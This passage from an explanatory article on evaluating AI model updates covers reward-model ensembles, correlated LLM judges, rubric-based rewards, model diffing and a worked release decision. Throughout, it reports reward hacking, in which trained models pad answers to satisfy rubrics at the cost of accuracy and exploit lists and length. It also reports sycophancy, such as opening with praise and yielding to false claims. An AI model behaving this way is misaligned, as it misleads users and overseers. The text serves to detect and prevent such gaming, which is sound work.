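Coste and colleagues used a larger model as the judge of true quality, as in the OpenAI experiments on overoptimisation. They also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed, because human raters typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, true quality did not decline under either cautious rule. The final score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or 75% with the reversed labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drift. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited the assistant's improvement.

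The rules differ only in how pessimistic they are, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show with one formula:

$$R = -\beta \ln\left(\text{mean of } e^{-R_i/\beta}\right)$$

The result is close to the average reward when $\beta$ is very large and close to the lowest reward when $\beta$ is very small. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. This approximation is poor when one reward is far from the rest. With $\beta = 1$, it gives the bad answer a score of 1.0, while the full formula gives 2.2, which is still below the good answer's score.

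None of these rules helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in reward models trained on real human preferences. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers that raters had compared, and were no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. After the assistant was trained against five reward models together, about half of its answers contained lists. In a separate task, summaries doubled in length. All five models rewarded these habits, so comparing their scores did not reveal the problem. They had been trained on the same comparisons and extrapolated in similar ways to answers unlike any in the data.

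Combining reward models can help more when the models are more varied. Eisenstein and colleagues compared groups of reward models that had separate first stages of training with groups whose models shared the same first stage. On a summarisation task, answers chosen by the first kind of group beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for a single reward model.

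LLM judges share mistakes too. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4.

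Judges need to be accurate as well as independent. Adding weaker judges to three strong ones brought more independent evidence, but the three strong judges alone still had the most accurate majority vote, at 93.3%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single judge beat the whole panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of examples with trusted labels, which would expose a mistake that all the judges make.

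### Scores that training never uses

A team can also keep one measure out of training and watch whether its scores agree with the others. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer.

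Both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. A team with both scores could have gone back to the earlier version, but a team with only the training judge's score would have seen steady progress. The warning sign is that the scores moved in opposite directions. The difference in their levels matters less, because one judge may simply be stricter.

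The outside judge has to be independent in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues used two evaluators, one trained on the same preferences as their reward models and one that was not. The second detected more reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They showed the model the marking criteria and had it write answers, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the criteria. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In four training runs, the narrowing of the gap closely tracked the marks from a panel of stronger judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest marks.

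A test can also become unreliable even if it is never used in training, because a team that repeatedly chooses versions by their test scores selects partly for luck. The team therefore needs a second set of questions that it uses only for the final candidate, and new questions once it has used that set several times. Running the old version on the new questions as well makes the two versions comparable. If the old version drops from 82 to 78 on them and the new version gets 80, the new version is 2 points better, even though the published score has fallen from 82 to 80.

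Reward models also need updating, and weak ones need it often. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that fresh expert feedback realigned a simple reward model each time, but training overoptimised it again within 200 steps. A reward model trained on richer feedback was much more robust.

### Detailed rubrics as rewards

A reward model gives each response a single number, which makes its mistakes hard to find. If the training reward comes from a rubric instead, a team can see which criteria a response met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to meet those criteria.

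On HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the best version trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. Using the same criteria for every question worked less well. The result supports using rubrics, though the judge in the final test was the same model that had supplied the training rewards.

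Later studies with other judges found serious gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge, then asked three other judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare it with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so adding material usually raised the score.

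The weaker judge more often gave credit that wasn't deserved. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to adding up the criteria. In a sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the score as a correct decision to send someone to hospital, and the reminder is far easier to learn. The study tried sorting related criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The physicians' criteria in the table were not used in training.

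| | Before training | Criteria added up | Criteria grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on detailed rubrics | 26.6 | 32.1 | 35.0 |
| Score on physicians' separate criteria | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the sum replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The model trained on groups met both in about half the length. A version with answers 42% shorter scored no better on the physicians' criteria, so shortening alone wasn't enough. Grouping recovered only part of the loss, and the untrained model still did best on those criteria.

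The same study had better results for ordinary conversation. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the rubric-trained model for dialogue, though one did so only narrowly, and both almost always preferred it for writing. Medical advice may be unusually easy to spoil with extra material, because one urgent instruction can matter more than everything else in the reply.

Yang and colleagues tried to make gaming harder by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always worked. Late in training, this raised Claude's marks on scientific questions from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, and on medical questions from 28.2% to as much as 30.1%. The method slowed the scores' decline from their peaks but did not prevent it.

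Some gains do show up in independent evaluations. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), adding an expert-guided rubric to a search system's reward improved its answers according to two judges who didn't see the rubric. The gains were small, about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the first judge. Who writes the rubric also matters. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that LLM judges reached about 85% accuracy with rubrics written by people, 27 points higher than with rubrics they wrote themselves.

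A team that trains on rubrics can also test its warning system by planting known biases in the judge, since a system that misses a planted bias will probably miss a natural one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so that they knew what the model might exploit and could see when it started.

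### Searching for differences nobody predicted

All these methods require someone to decide what to measure. Automated comparison tools instead look for differences between two models and describe them. *VibeCheck* (2024) presents a tool that gives a language model small batches of answers from both models and asks it to propose traits that set them apart. The tool then checks each trait on new examples. Judges have to agree on which answer shows more of the trait, and the trait should help predict which model wrote an answer. The tool also tests whether the trait predicts which answer people preferred.

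That last check matters for release decisions. If a new assistant uses more headings and people don't care, the team can leave the headings as they are. If it praises users more and people prefer it for that reason, the team has found a problem that would have appeared as an improvement in a preference score.

Other tools look inside the models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a method that uses models' internal features with an improved version of the simpler approach, in which a language model reads the answers. The simpler approach did about as well and usually found broader differences in behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes its internal method as a first step whose findings need rigorous checking.

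These tools can find only differences that appear in the conversations they are given. If a fault occurs in 1% of conversations, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one case. The tools also produce false alarms. If a tool tests 100 differences that don't exist, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so the team needs to use fresh prompts to retest any that pass.

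### Giving testers the power to stop a release

After April 2025, OpenAI promised to let testers' doubts block a release, but testers are often wrong too. At the invented rates in the GPT-4o example, they would object to six bad updates and 18 good ones out of every 100, so a permanent veto would block three good updates for every bad one. If any serious objection instead paused the release for two days, the team could use that time to check whether the objection was right. The pauses would total 48 days over those 100 updates.

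Blind comparison is a good first check. Testers see pairs of answers in random order, without knowing which version produced each, and pick the one that breaks the company's guidelines on behaviour. If they pick the version they had objected to in 28 of 40 pairs, the result is unlikely to be luck, since guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time. The method doesn't work as well when testers can recognise a version by an obvious habit. Testers should also compare the new version with one from several months ago, to catch gradual changes.

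Testers can make a vague objection testable by writing down a prediction before anyone sees the A/B results, such as an 80% chance that the new version gives in to false claims more often than the old one. The team then counts how often each version does so. One way to score such predictions is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The tester in this example gets 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. After a few dozen predictions, the team will have some idea whose objections to take seriously.

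Enlarging a panel of testers helps less when their errors are correlated. The formula for LLM judges also applies to people. With a correlation of 0.3, five testers are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones, and 20 are equivalent to only 3.0. With a correlation of 0.1, five testers are equivalent to 3.6. A team would therefore gain more by recruiting a nurse, a teacher and a programmer than by adding 15 more model designers who share an office.

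### Asking again weeks later

Testers and quick ratings cannot show whether advice turned out to be good, so a company has to ask users later, for instance whether the repair held or the form was accepted. To compare the two versions, it can leave a random group on the old one for two months and send both groups the same questions. The timing of the questions can change the answers a good deal. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, the appeal of warmer models faded over time.

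The main obstacles are sample size and time. Suppose 80% of users of the old version say its advice worked, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 79% among users of the new one. It needs about 25,000 replies from each group. If 5% of people reply, the team must ask half a million in each group, which is easy for ChatGPT but impossible for most small companies. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, particularly if the people with the worst experiences have stopped using the assistant.

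The company may have replaced the model by the time users give their answers two months later, but those answers are still useful for checking the quick scores. After ten releases, a team can see which of thumbs-up rates, return visits and testers' judgements best predicted the answers, and rely more on that score. If the team then trains on it, it has to check again whether the score still predicts what users say later.

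### A release decision

Suppose a team is comparing a new version of its assistant with the current one. All the figures here are invented.

| | Weight | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.4 | 74 | 77 |
| Warmth | 0.3 | 68 | 78 |
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 88 | 85 |
| Index | | 76.4 | 79.7 |

The index is up 3.3 points, 3.0 of them from warmth. Three of the five testers say the new version agrees with users too readily. The team pauses the release for a few days and runs its checks.

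| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Accuracy is below the minimum of 87, and warmth is above the target of 72 | Don't release; retrain with both limits |
| Several judges | Three LLM judges prefer the new version, but people prefer it in only 54% of 200 pairs | Treat the judges' agreement as weak evidence |
| Scores kept out of training | An outside judge finds a gain of 2 points in helpfulness; accuracy falls by 2.7 points on 4,000 new questions | Keep the gain in helpfulness; treat the loss of accuracy as real |
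| Grouped rubric | The share of replies that give the right answer and stick to it under pressure falls from 71% to 58% | Don't release; add this measure to the reward |
| Automated comparison | The share of replies that open with praise rises from 9% to 31%, confirmed on fresh prompts | Find out which part of the training caused it |
| Testers | They pick out the new version as too agreeable in 28 of 40 blind pairs, as they had predicted | Uphold the objection |
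| Later outcomes | No results yet | Plan a follow-up for whichever version is released |

The team should keep the current version and retrain the new one with a minimum for accuracy and a limit on warmth. The new version is worth retraining because its improvement in helpfulness seems to be partly real. Retraining would delay a small gain in helpfulness by a week or two, but releasing now would give users more wrong answers from an assistant that sounds friendlier.

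If accuracy had held up on the new questions and the testers had done no better than chance in the blind comparison, the team should have released the new version despite the testers' objection. The decision would be harder if the current version had a serious fault that the new one fixed, such as failing to notice signs that a user was in danger. The team might then release the new version at once, with a system prompt telling it not to flatter users, and replace it as soon as the retrained version was ready.
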